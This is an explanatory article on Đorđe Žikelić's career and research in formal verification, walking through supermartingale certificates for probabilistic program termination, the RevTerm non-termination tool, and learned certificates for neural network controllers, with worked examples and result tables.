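# Đorđe Žikelić: career and research, from the ISTA doctorate to faculty posts in Singapore

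## Education in Belgrade and Cambridge, and a first research project in Austria (2010–2018)

Đorđe Žikelić (also written Djordje Zikelic) is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Most of the systems he studies depend partly on chance. He is an assistant professor in the College of Computing and Data Science at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, and NTU's *Faculty at CCDS* lists him among the 2026 arrivals.

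### School and university

Žikelić attended the Mathematical High School in Belgrade from 2010 to 2014, according to his CV. Ognjanović (2016), in *50 godina Matematičke gimnazije*, traces the school to 1962, when Professor Vojin Dajović urged a Yugoslav federal education committee to open special schools for young mathematicians. Žikelić won bronze medals at international olympiads in junior science and astronomy (2010) and in astronomy and astrophysics (2014), and he was first reserve for Serbia's 2014 mathematics team. In *Publications*, he also lists a 2014 geometry paper on quadrilaterals and conics, written with Đorđe Baralić and Branko Grbić.

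He then studied mathematics at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, from 2014 to 2018. Scholarships from the college and the Cambridge Trust paid his fees and living costs. He received both a Bachelor of Arts and a Master of Mathematics in 2018 (Žikelić, 2024). Much of his work there was in pure mathematics. In the summer of 2017 he worked with Alexei Kovalev on Morse theory, the study of a space's shape through functions defined on it. For Part III, the master's year, he wrote an essay on Lagrangians of hypergraphs under the combinatorialist Imre Leader.

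An edge of a graph joins two points, while an edge of a hypergraph may contain more. If the points have nonnegative weights that add up to 1, one can multiply the weights within each edge and add up the products. The Lagrangian is the largest total that any choice of weights achieves. For a triangle, the best choice is 1/3 on each corner, which gives three products of 1/9 and a total of 1/3. Mykhaylo Tyomkyn credits the notion to Motzkin and Straus, who used it in 1965 for a new proof of Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have if it contains no large cluster of mutually joined points. In their proof, the Lagrangian of a graph whose largest such cluster has k points is (1 − 1/k)/2. Equal weights on all n points give a total of e/n², where e is the number of edges. This total cannot exceed the Lagrangian, so e is at most n²(1 − 1/k)/2. Žikelić's later publications do not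 deal with hypergraphs.

### The summer of 2016

He entered computer science through an internship between his second and third years at Cambridge. From June to September 2016 he worked at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA), in Klosterneuburg near Vienna, under Krishnendu Chatterjee and Petr Novotný, who would later supervise his doctorate. The internship led to two papers, both of which list his affiliation as the University of Cambridge. One, on whether programs that make random choices stop running, appeared in January 2017 at POPL, a main conference on programming languages. The other, on planning under uncertainty, appeared the following month at AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence. The POPL paper lists its authors alphabetically, so his place at the end doesn't indicate how much of the work he did.

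The POPL paper draws on ideas that run through most of Žikelić's later work. Testing runs a program on examples, so it can find faults but in general cannot show that there are none. Formal verification tries to overcome this limitation with a proof that covers every case. Žikelić's doctoral thesis, *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems* (2023), starts from the same limitation of testing.

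A stochastic system's next state depends partly on chance, as with a robot that has noisy sensors or a network that loses messages. Requiring every run of such a system to be correct is usually too strict. Žikelić points out that no software would pass if the analysis allowed for every conceivable hardware failure. Researchers instead ask whether the system meets the requirement with probability 1, or at least with some stated probability.

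Probabilistic programs and controllers recur in this work. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values while it runs, so it behaves as a stochastic system. A controller, or policy, is a rule, now often a neural network, that chooses an action in each state. Work on programs usually involves proving something about an existing system, while work on controllers may also involve choosing the rule.

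No algorithm can decide every case when the system has infinitely many states, as it does once a program draws real numbers from a continuous range. This follows from Rice's theorem, a classical result about what computers can decide about programs. Researchers therefore look for a certificate, which is a function of the system's state that meets certain conditions. These conditions can be checked one step at a time, and together they prove a property of whole runs. For example, if a loop lowers a whole number n by at least 1 on each pass and stops at zero, n itself certifies that the loop ends, so nobody has to follow a run to check.

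This simple version fails when steps are random, because a quantity that tends to fall may still rise on some steps. The solution is to require the fall only on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, does not exceed its present value. This does not guarantee that a run ends, because a constant is also a supermartingale. A ranking supermartingale is nonnegative and falls by at least a fixed amount ε in expectation at each step until the run reaches a target. Žikelić credits the notion to 2013 work by Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan.

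Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, include a small program that makes a good worked example. A number x starts at 10. At each step it goes down by 1 with probability 3/4 and up by 1 with probability 1/4, and the program stops when x reaches 0. The expected change is

3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × (+1) = −1/2,

so x itself is a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1/2. After n steps, its expected value is 10 minus half the expected number of steps that the run has actually taken by then. That value cannot drop below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most 20, however large n is. If there were any positive chance of running for ever, the expected number of steps would grow without limit as n grew. So the program stops with probability 1. Here the average is exactly 20, because the drift is exactly 1/2 and every run ends at exactly 0.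 In general the argument gives an upper limit, the starting value divided by ε.

Failing to find such a certificate doesn't rule out termination, though. If the walk goes up or down with equal probability, it still reaches 0 with probability 1, but its average time to do so is infinite. It therefore has no ranking supermartingale, since one would imply a finite average.

### Stochastic invariants

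The falling condition has to hold in every state the program can reach, but in general nobody can compute that set exactly. Verifiers instead use an invariant, a condition attached to each point in the program that holds whenever a run arrives there. The states that satisfy an invariant include every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones.

An ordinary invariant ignores probability, so a state that one run in a billion reaches counts as much as one that every run visits. If the walk above had a trap at 20, where any run that climbs that high stays forever, the program would behave almost the same in practice. But it would no longer stop with probability 1, and x would no longer fall in every reachable state. A ranking supermartingale that covered all reachable states would prove termination with probability 1, which is now false, so no such function can exist.

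Chatterjee and his co-authors answered this with the stochastic invariant. It consists of a set of states (formally, one condition for each point in the program) and a number p, where a run of the program has probability at most p of ever leaving the set. If the program leaves some choices open, for example because it depends on unknown inputs, the bound must hold however those choices are made. An ordinary invariant is the case p = 0, while a larger p allows the set to leave out states that a run is unlikely to reach.

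In the walk with a trap, the natural set is "x is at most 19". One can work out p exactly by watching 3 to the power x. From any x between 1 and 19, its expected next value is

3/4 × 3^(x−1) + 1/4 × 3^(x+1) = 3^x,

so on average it stays where it began, at 3^10. The run ends either at 20, where the quantity is 3^20, or at 0, where it is 1. If q is the chance of ending at 20, then 3^10 = q × 3^20 + (1 − q), and q comes to 1/59,050. The set with p = 1/59,050 is a stochastic invariant, and inside it x still falls by 1/2 at each step in expectation.

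The paper's main theorem is that this is enough. If a ranking supermartingale works inside the set, its value falls by at least ε in expectation at each step until the run terminates or leaves the set. By the earlier argument, one of these two events happens with probability 1. The run leaves the set with probability at most p, so it terminates with probability at least 1 − p. For the walk with a trap, that means at least 59,049/59,050.

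The argument does not require the program to be a simple walk. In one of the paper's examples, x starts at 30 and y at 20, and each pass adds a random amount to both, raising x by 3/8 on average and lowering y by 3/8. The program stops when y falls below zero, but hangs forever if x reaches zero or lower first. This can happen because there is a tiny chance that x falls by at least 1/8 on each of the first 240 passes. Chatterjee and colleagues use the stochastic invariant "x is at least 1", with p = 1/100,000, and a ranking supermartingale built on 8y to conclude that the program terminates with probability at least 0.99999.

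To find p when no simple formula is available, the paper introduces repulsing supermartingales, functions which show that runs tend to move away from the forbidden states. Such a function is nonnegative on the forbidden states, starts below zero, and falls by at least ε in expectation at each step until a run enters them. If it also never changes by more than a fixed amount in one step, Azuma's inequality limits how likely it is to rise despite this expected fall. The chance of first entering the forbidden states at step n then shrinks geometrically with n, and summing over n gives p.

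A computer can do the search. For programs with linear arithmetic, it writes the function as a linear expression with unknown coefficients and turns the conditions into linear inequalities. If the set is given and is a conjunction of linear inequalities, linear programming decides in polynomial time whether a suitable function exists. If the set is also unknown, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and the problem is much harder but still decidable.

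The experiments cover three small programs, each with a set supplied in advance, and the authors present them only as a check that the concepts are relevant. One program has two counters, x and y, and picks one of them at random on each pass. When picked, x goes up with probability 3/4 and otherwise down, while y goes down with probability 3/4 and otherwise up. The program hangs if x reaches 0 before y does. The method gives an upper bound on the chance of hanging of 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ when the program starts from x = 1000 and y = 10, and 0.019 when it starts from x = 400 and y = 50.

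The second figure is a correct bound but a very loose one. The calculation used for the trap shows that the chance of x ever falling from 400 to 0 is at most (1/3)^400, which is smaller than 10⁻¹⁹⁰. Azuma's inequality gives a looser bound because it uses only the walk's drift and largest possible step. Chatterjee and colleagues say that their bounds need not be tight. The theorem about 1 − p will probably outlast this method of computing p, since it accepts a value of p from any source. Žikelić returned to the search for better certificates during his doctorate. Other researchers have also used stochastic invariants. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) relies on them in its rules for bounding the probability of termination.

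Repulsing supermartingales are also useful on their own for finding bugs. One constructed for the states where a program stops proves that the program has a positive chance of never stopping. A weaker version, with ε = 0, applies to the random walk with equal odds and proves that its average running time is infinite.

### Planning with a guaranteed minimum

In the AAAI paper, *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*, Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016) study an agent that acts without seeing the full state of its environment (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). They look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose payoff always stays above a set threshold. In their example, a mining robot that gambles on the type of ore averages 45 but may get 0, while one that uses its sensor first always gets 25. With a threshold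 of 5, the best plan is to try a slow, safe method twice and only then use the sensor, which gives 37 on average and never less than 6.25. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018), working without Žikelić, relaxed the requirement so that the payoff only has to clear the threshold with a given probability.

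## Doctorate in Krishnendu Chatterjee's group: proving properties of programs (2018–2023)

Žikelić returned to ISTA in September 2018 to start his doctorate under Chatterjee. Novotný, who had moved to Masaryk University in Brno, co-supervised him, and the two regularly visited each other in Brno and Vienna. A Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship supported Žikelić until 2020, and a European Research Council grant also helped fund the research.

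In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Žikelić thanks Chatterjee for the freedom to pursue his own ideas and for practical help such as job interview tips. He thanks Novotný equally. He writes that support from Thomas Henzinger, who led another group at ISTA but was not formally a supervisor, was instrumental in his decision to pursue an academic career. Henzinger also sat on the thesis committee with Chatterjee, Novotný and Andreas Podelski of the University of Freiburg. Caroline Muller chaired the defence.

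In the summer of 2019, Žikelić supervised an intern, Ehsan Kafshdar Goharshady, who became a co-author of two of the three results described below. In 2022 Žikelić was a finalist for Meta's PhD fellowship in programming languages.

The 256-page thesis came out on 15 November 2023. It mainly concerns how a computer can automatically prove that a stochastic system with infinitely many states reaches a target or stays out of danger, even if the system may run for ever. Most earlier automatic methods could handle only a limited number of steps, or only programs that end. Three of the main chapters deal with programs and two with neural controllers, which Žikelić studied with Mathias Lechner.

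### Ranking a program by several quantities

A single ranking supermartingale has to fall on average at every step, which is awkward for nested loops. Suppose the outer loop lowers y by 1 on each pass, and the inner loop counts x down from y. Then x rises whenever the inner loop restarts, and y stays constant while the inner loop runs. For ordinary programs, the standard solution is to compare the pairs (y, x) in dictionary order, so that a fall in y outweighs any rise in x.

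*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) extended this remedy to probabilistic programs. At each step, some quantity on the list must fall by at least 1 in expectation and those before it must not rise in expectation, while those after it may change in any way. But the method also requires every quantity to be nonnegative in every reachable state, which rules out some very simple programs. In one of Žikelić's examples, each pass of the inner loop subtracts 1 from x and adds a draw from a normal distribution, and the loop stops once x is negative. The loop stops with probability 1, but a normal draw can be arbitrarily low, so x can finish at any negative value, and no linear function that falls as x falls stays nonnegative.

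For ordinary programs, it is enough for the quantities up to and including the falling one to be nonnegative at that step. Žikelić gives a counterexample to the same rule for probabilistic programs. A quantity Y starts at 1. At step t, counting from 0, it drops by 2/p with probability p = 1/4 × 1/2^t, and otherwise rises by 1/(1 − p). The process stops when Y becomes negative. The expected change is −2 + 1 = −1 at every step, but only because the drops get larger as they become less likely. Y is nonnegative for as long as the process runs, so under the rule it should stop. But only a drop can stop it, and the probabilities of a drop (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to 1/2, so the process runs for ever with probability at least 1/2.

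Chatterjee, Ehsan Kafshdar Goharshady, Novotný and colleagues fixed the rule in *On Lexicographic Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2021) by adding a condition on every quantity on the list up to and including the falling one. The average of the quantity's next value must not be negative when all outcomes are treated as zero except those in which the run ends or an earlier quantity becomes the one that falls. The counterexample violates this condition at step 0, where the only such outcome takes Y to −7 with probability 1/4, giving an average of −1.75. A list that meets all the conditions is called a generalized lexicographic ranking supermartingale. A preprint, *Proving Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs via Incremental Pruning* (2020), already contained a version of the idea.

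The proof that this is enough is by contradiction. Suppose the program has a positive probability of running forever. The list is finite, so on such a run at least one quantity is the falling one at infinitely many steps. Consider the earliest such quantity on the list. After some point, no quantity before it is the falling one again. From then on, the chosen quantity's expected value never rises, and it drops by 1 at each step where that quantity is the falling one. The expected value starts out finite, and the new condition stops it from sinking below zero. The expected number of those steps must then be finite, which contradicts the assumption that there are infinitely many.

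For the nested loops with normal draws, the proof uses three functions. The first is 1 while the program runs and 0 once it has ended. The second is 2y + 2 at the head of the outer loop and 2y + 1 at the head of the inner loop, so it falls by 1 on entering the inner loop and again on leaving it. The third is x + 1, which falls by 1 on average with each pass of the inner loop. Because the draws have no lower limit, Žikelić then has to adjust these functions at very negative values to satisfy the new condition.

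An algorithm can find such lists for programs with linear arithmetic. It uses linear programming to find a linear function that ranks as many of the program's steps as possible, sets those steps aside, and repeats with the rest. If every random draw is bounded, the algorithm finds a linear certificate in polynomial time whenever one exists for the given invariant. With unbounded draws it is still fast and its proofs are still valid, but it may miss some certificates. The thesis includes proofs and worked examples for this work but no benchmark tests, so it's hard to tell how often the extra power matters in practice.

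### A complete method for bounding the probability of termination

If a program might run forever, it is useful to know how likely it is to end. The 2016 internship had produced a way to prove a bound on this probability by combining a stochastic invariant with a proof of termination inside it, but there was no guarantee that every true bound had a proof of this form. At the CAV conference in 2022, Žikelić, Chatterjee, Amir Kafshdar Goharshady and Tobias Meggendorfer showed that every true bound does have such a proof, which makes the method complete. The method is also sound, meaning that it proves only true bounds.

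Their construction takes the set of states from which the program has a good chance of ending, regardless of its nondeterministic choices. A run that never ends will, with probability 1, eventually leave this set by reaching states from which ending is unlikely.

They also replaced repulsing supermartingales, which cannot certify every stochastic invariant. The new certificate, a stochastic invariant indicator, is a nonnegative function f of the state that does not rise in expectation and is at most p at the start. The stochastic invariant consists of the reachable states where f is below 1. This works because a nonnegative quantity that starts at p and doesn't rise on average can reach 1 with probability at most p. Nothing is lost in the other direction, since the exact probability of leaving a set is itself a function of this kind. For the earlier random walk that starts at 10 and has a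 trap at 20, one can take

f(x) = (3^x − 1)/(3^20 − 1),

which at x = 10 equals 1/59,050, the exact probability of ending in the trap.

Žikelić illustrates the gain with a short program. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and doubles x until it is at least 1. Then, depending on a fair coin toss, it either ends or enters an endless loop. The program ends with probability 0.5, but other researchers had proved that it has no repulsing supermartingale. In the new method, the stochastic invariant is everything except the endless loop, with p = 0.5. Within this invariant, the logarithm of 1/x falls by a fixed amount with each doubling, which gives the ranking supermartingale. Together, the invariant and the supermartingale give a bound of 0.5, which is exact.

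This kind of completeness guarantees that a proof exists, but not that a computer will find one. The proof for the doubling program relies on a logarithm, which the team's algorithm could not have produced because it searches only for polynomials of a degree fixed in advance. The algorithm writes both certificates with unknown coefficients at each point in the program, turns the conditions into constraints on those coefficients, and passes the constraints to a solver. Žikelić calls this relatively complete, meaning that the constraints have a solution if polynomial certificates of the chosen degree exist. For degrees above 1, the invariant must also be a closed and bounded set, and certain auxiliary polynomials must have a high enough degree. Even when a solution exists, the solver may fail to find it in practice.

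The walk with a trap shows how much the restriction can weaken the provable bound. The walk's exact indicator is exponential in x. The best quadratic function is x²/400, which is 1/4 at the starting point. A search limited to quadratics can therefore prove only that the walk ends with probability at least 3/4, although the true probability is 59,049/59,050.

The experiments used quadratics, on random walks and some programs from the 2016 internship paper. The tool found a bound for every program in under six seconds, including programs that earlier methods could not handle. Many of the bounds are loose, though. One walk starts at 10, moves each time by a random amount between −2 and 1, ends if it falls below 0 and hangs if it reaches 100. The tool proved that it ends with probability at least 0.88, but by a standard exponential estimate, the chance of hanging is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Žikelić attributes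 the loose bounds to the limited templates and to the solver, which tends to fail as p gets smaller even when a solution exists.

### Finding endless runs by reversing the program

Failing to prove that a program ends doesn't show that it has a bug. To report a bug, a tool has to prove that the program can run for ever, and no finite run is enough to prove this. Some tools look for a cycle that repeats exactly, but a program can also run for ever without repeating, for example if a variable keeps growing.

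Chatterjee, Ehsan Kafshdar Goharshady, Novotný and colleagues used a different approach in *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* (2021). They worked mainly with ordinary programs that have free choices, such as unknown inputs. In their running example, the outer loop continues while x is at least 9. On each pass, the program sets x to any integer, sets y to 10x, and then adds 1 to x until x exceeds y. Whether a run ends depends on the integers chosen.

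The method first fixes the free choice, here by always setting x to 9, and then reverses every step of the program. A state can lead to the end of the original program exactly when the reversed program can get from the end to that state. So an invariant of the reversed program covers every state from which the original can still end, and perhaps some others. In the example, the program ends only with x at most 8, and no reversed step raises x, so "x is at most 8" is such an invariant at the heads of both loops. But the program can start with x = 9, which lies outside the invariant. No run from that state ends under the fixed choice, so the original program can run for ever.

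This helps in practice because good tools for finding invariants already exist and work on the reversed program without change. The idea also applies to probabilistic programs whose random draws have only countably many possible values. If such a program can reach a state from which no sequence of draws leads to termination, it reaches that state with positive probability, so its probability of terminating is less than 1. For these programs, the proof may fix the free choices but must hold for every possible outcome of the random draws.

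Every program that can run for ever has a proof by reversal, but the search is again limited to polynomials, this time for the free choices as well as the invariants. One of the thesis's examples runs for ever only if a choice is 0 on each of the first 99 passes and at least 1 on the hundredth. A polynomial that made these choices correctly would need degree at least 99. The algorithm therefore has a second check, which looks for an endless run from some later state and uses a separate tool to prove that the program can reach that state. With this check, constants are enough for the example.

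The team built the method into a tool, RevTerm, and tested it on 335 programs from TermComp'19, a 2019 competition for termination tools. Of these, 111 can run for ever and 223 always end. The remaining program encodes the Collatz conjecture, and nobody knew whether it always ends. The table shows how many programs each tool proved could run for ever, with a limit of 60 seconds per attempt. StarExec is the competition's computing platform.

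| Tool | Team's own machine | StarExec |
|---|---|---|
| RevTerm | 107 | 103 |
| VeryMax | 103 | 102 |
| AProVE | not run | 99 |
| Ultimate | 97 | 97 |
| LoAT | not run | 96 |

In his *Research Statement* (2024), Žikelić writes that RevTerm outperformed every termination tool in the competition, in both the number of bugs found and running time, but the counting favours RevTerm. In the tests on the team's own machine, its score includes every program that at least one of 300 settings solved, and its average time of 1.2 seconds uses the fastest successful setting for each program. With the best single solver, all the settings together solved 98. VeryMax, AProVE and Ultimate also spend part of their time trying to prove that programs end, which RevTerm doesn't attempt. The result is good evidence that the method covers most of these bugs, but it doesn't show that a single run of RevTerm would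 beat a single run of VeryMax. *Proving Non-termination by Program Reversal* states that the goal was to demonstrate the method's generality rather than build an optimized tool.

### Amazon and the cost of a code change

Žikelić did two internships as an applied scientist with Amazon's Prime Video Automated Reasoning team in London. By his account, he did the first remotely from October 2020 to January 2021 and the second from August to October 2022. Pauline Bolignano and Bor-Yuh Evan Chang supervised the first, which led to a paper with them and Franco Raimondi at PLDI 2022, a major programming languages conference.

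The problem was to find how much more time, or some other resource, a program could use after a code change. Earlier sound methods worked by matching the two versions line by line, which is difficult if a programmer has restructured the code. The new method analyses each version separately. For the new version, it looks for a potential, a function that is always at least the remaining resource use. For the old version, it looks for an anti-potential, which is never more than the remaining resource use. Subtracting the anti-potential from the potential at the start gives an upper limit on the increase.

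Suppose that the old version takes n steps on an input of size n, the new one takes n + 5, and n can be anything up to 100. An upper limit of 105 for the new version and a lower limit of 0 for the old one are both correct, but together they show only that the increase is at most 105. Using the functions n + 5 and n as the limits gives the true increase, 5. The method therefore searches for both functions at once and tries to make their difference small. Žikelić reports that the Amazon Science blog featured the work and that he presented it at a workshop run by the team behind Infer, Meta's program analyser. This suggests that industry was interested in the work, though not necessarily that it used it.

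### Bidding games

Žikelić's work on bidding games began with a rotation project in Henzinger's group, where he met Guy Avni. In these games, two players move a token around a graph, and before each move they bid for the right to choose where it goes. The rules for who pays vary. In an all-pay game, for example, both players pay their bids. Budgets carry over between rounds, so a player who wins an unimportant move may be unable to afford a crucial one later. This makes the games a natural model for repeated auctions, such as those for online advertising slots. ISTA lists four conference papers on bidding games by Žikelić and Avni from 2019 to 2023, including one on games in which a player has only partial information about the other's budget. Žikelić mentions a "somewhat surprising" link to his work on program verification: martingale theory, the source of his termination certificates, also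 helped in designing optimal bidding strategies.

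## Work with Mathias Lechner and Thomas Henzinger on neural networks (2020–2023)

Alongside his work on programs, Žikelić spent much of his doctorate on neural networks. His main collaborator on neural networks was Mathias Lechner, a researcher at ISTA who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by 2022. Thomas Henzinger, the ISTA group leader who had encouraged Žikelić towards an academic career, co-wrote all six main papers described here. Four of the six name Žikelić and Lechner as equal contributors. Žikelić writes in his thesis that working with Lechner affected his development as a researcher more than any other collaboration.

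### Low-precision and Bayesian networks

Most verification methods assume that a neural network computes with exact real numbers. Many devices run quantized networks, which save time and energy by storing numbers in a few bits, often eight, and rounding during computation. Henzinger, Lechner and Mirco Giacobbe had already shown that a property of the original network may not hold after quantization, so a proof has to account for the rounding.

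In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved that quantization makes verification harder in theory. Verification is NP-complete for common networks with exact arithmetic, which implies that a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. For quantized networks, with requirements written as formulas about bits, they showed that it is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems lie outside NP. However, the proof uses numbers with exponentially many bits. At a fixed width of eight bits, a computer can still check a counterexample quickly by running the network, so the theorem alone does not explain why tools for eight-bit networks were slow. The three also simplified the constraints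 that such tools have to solve, which made verification up to a thousand times faster.

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for training networks that are easy to verify. The method feeds in a range of values around each image, computes the range of possible outputs, and penalizes the network if another class could score higher than the correct one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the trained network provably classified 95.6% of test images correctly even if an attacker shifted every pixel by up to 4 units. The best earlier figure was 53%. The method did not work well on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where one network reached 83.1% accuracy with no proven robustness, and another was provably robust on 22.4% of images but had an ordinary accuracy of only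 30.0%.

A Bayesian neural network draws its weights at random from learned distributions, which lets it represent uncertainty. These distributions usually have no upper or lower limit, so a Bayesian controller typically has some chance of choosing an unsafe action. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) found an interval around each weight's mean such that the controller is safe when all its weights fall within their intervals. The controller then rejects any draw outside them.

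The proof of safety is a second, ordinary neural network that marks out a set of states. The set must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and no permitted draw of the weights may take the system out of it. A run that starts in the set never leaves it, so the guarantee has no time limit. A solver checks the conditions and returns any violation as a new training example.

### Learning a certificate for a random system

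In the Bayesian paper, only the controller's weights were random. If random disturbances also affect the system, there may be no useful set of states that it is certain never to leave. Lechner and Žikelić therefore turned to supermartingales, which Žikelić had used to analyze probabilistic programs. His program-analysis tools had searched for polynomials of a fixed degree, whereas the new method represented the certificate as a neural network, which can express many more functions.

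Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues first applied this to stability in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021). They call a system stable if, from any state, it converges with probability 1 to a chosen region and stays there. They assumed that the system never leaves the region once inside, so they only had to prove that it gets there. A ranking supermartingale proves this and, as with programs, also gives an upper bound on the average time it takes.

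The method is a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network V that assigns a number to each state. For each state in a grid, it simulates several random next steps and averages V over the resulting states. Training penalizes V wherever this average is not far enough below V's value at the starting state. V is only a candidate at this stage because the averages are estimates.

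The verifier then has to establish the fall for certain, at infinitely many states. At a single state, it divides the possible disturbances into small cells and computes an upper limit for V over each cell. It weights these limits by probability to get a guaranteed upper limit on the expected next value. To cover the states between grid points, it uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the verifier checks at each grid point x that

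expected next value of V < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate V, the system's dynamics and the controller. Moving from a grid point to a state at most τ away changes V by at most L_V × τ. It also changes the controller's action by at most L_π × τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f × (L_π + 1) × τ, and V at the next state changes by at most L_V times that. The two changes in V add up to at most τK.

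For example, if all three constants are 1 and τ is 0.01, then K is 3 and the margin is 0.03. If V falls by 0.05 on average at a grid point, it falls by at least 0.02 on average at every state within 0.01 of that point. A finite number of checks can therefore prove the condition everywhere.

If a grid point fails the check, the verifier returns it to the learner, which draws more samples there and trains V again. The loop ends when every point passes or when time runs out, in which case the result is inconclusive. Training also penalizes large Lipschitz constants, because a smaller K allows a coarser grid.

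Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a simple linear system with limits on the control action and on an inverted pendulum, which the controller has to balance upright. Both tasks had a two-dimensional state and random disturbances. The loop found a valid certificate for the linear system after four rounds and 559 seconds, and for the pendulum after two rounds and 176 seconds. In these tests, the team trained the controller beforehand with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and then held it fixed. They only outlined how to train the controller and certificate together, and returned to the idea in a 2022 workshop paper. Žikelić also lists a paper on provably stabilizing controllers, presented in 2023, whose first author was Matin Ansaripour, an intern he had supervised.

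### Reaching a target while avoiding danger

Stability says nothing about what happens on the way to the region. A robot that is certain to reach its charging station may still hit a wall first. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, therefore considered reach-avoid specifications. These require the system to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a continuous function V of the state that meets four conditions:

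1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. V falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 in expectation at every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 10. Suppose that a run has probability q of ever reaching a state where V is at least 10. If each run stops when it reaches such a state or the target, the average final value of V is at least 10q, because V is never negative. But V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so 10q is at most 1 and q is at most 0.1. V thus combines the two parts of Žikelić's earlier method for programs, since the states where it is below 10 form a stochastic invariant and it acts as a ranking supermartingale within them. A run therefore reaches the target before V reaches 10 with probability at least 0.9. Such a run also avoids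 every unsafe state, because V is at least 10 in all of them.

The proof may understate the true probability, because it counts a run as a failure once V reaches 10, even if the run is still safe and later gets to the target. The method also cannot prove a probability of exactly 1 when there are unsafe states, because that would require an infinite threshold.

The loop now trains the controller and the certificate together. The penalty for insufficient decrease depends on where the controller sends the system, so training can reduce it by changing either network. The form of the certificate network guarantees the first condition. For the second and third, the verifier bounds V over whole grid cells, and for the fourth it uses the same margin τK as before. It also refines the grid between rounds.

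Žikelić and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks, again all two-dimensional, with a three-hour limit per run. They reused the linear system and the pendulum, and added a task in which an agent must pass between two obstacles. The table gives the highest probability they could prove in each setting. The first column of results is for a simpler method, which trains a ranking supermartingale without regard to safety and then calculates what it proves about safety. The last two columns are for a separate test in which the controller received only a fifth of the usual initial training.

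| Task | Ranking certificate only | Reach-avoid certificate | Undertrained controller, held fixed | Undertrained controller, trained further in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | failed | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | failed | failed |
| Obstacle avoidance | failed | 90.4% | failed | 80.9% |

The comparison supports including safety in training from the start, and the last two columns show that changing the controller can allow a proof to succeed when it would otherwise fail. But the pendulum result shows that the loop must start with a reasonable controller. The percentages are also a poor measure of each controller's quality. The undertrained controller gave the best result for the linear system, so the figures partly reflect what could be proved in a particular training run.

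The tasks were also easy in that the starting regions touched the edge of the target in the linear system and contained the whole target in the pendulum task. The experiments showed that the method could work, but they did not test it on long paths through dangerous surroundings.

### Building a long task from short ones

In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues handled longer tasks by splitting them into smaller ones. Abhinav Verma of Pennsylvania State University joined the team for this work. Their algorithm, CLAPS, accepts tasks written in SpectRL, an existing language that can express sequences of reach-avoid tasks and choices between alternatives. It turns the task into a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space. Each edge is a smaller reach-avoid task of getting from one region to the next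 without entering the states that are unsafe for that step.

The algorithm works forward from the start. For each edge, it repeatedly runs the learner-verifier loop to find the highest probability it can prove. It multiplies this by the best probability already proved for reaching the edge's starting region, and keeps the best product for each region. The multiplication is valid because each edge's guarantee holds from every state in its starting region, wherever the previous controller arrives. Extending a path can't raise its probability, so the algorithm skips any edge from a region whose probability is already below the required level. The final controller follows the best path, switching networks as it enters each region.

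The test environment was a square with sides of length 3, divided by walls into nine rooms. An agent subject to random disturbances had to travel from the bottom left room to the top right one. A controller trained for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the earlier method could not prove any probability of success for it. With a limit of four hours per subtask, CLAPS found a path of three subtasks with proved success probabilities of about 72%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to a guarantee of 33.0% for the full journey. The simplest route, through the bottom right room, failed verification.

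A guarantee of 33% would be useless for a real robot, though it is a lower limit and may be far below the true success rate. None of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three controllers hit a wall. The guarantee also weakens quickly as tasks grow longer. Ten subtasks, each with a proved probability of 75%, would give less than 6% overall.

This is why the team also looked for a better bound on each subtask. They showed that a reach-avoid supermartingale always shrinks by some factor γ < 1 in expectation at each step where the fourth condition applies. If the system moves at most a distance Δ per step, V can rise by at most L_V × Δ per step. Writing λ for the value that V must reach in unsafe states, a run needs at least N = (λ − 1)/(L_V × Δ) steps, rounded down, to get from the start into danger. The probability of success is then at least

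1 − γ^N/λ,

whereas the earlier bound was 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1, N is 18 and the bound rises from 0.90 to about 0.917.

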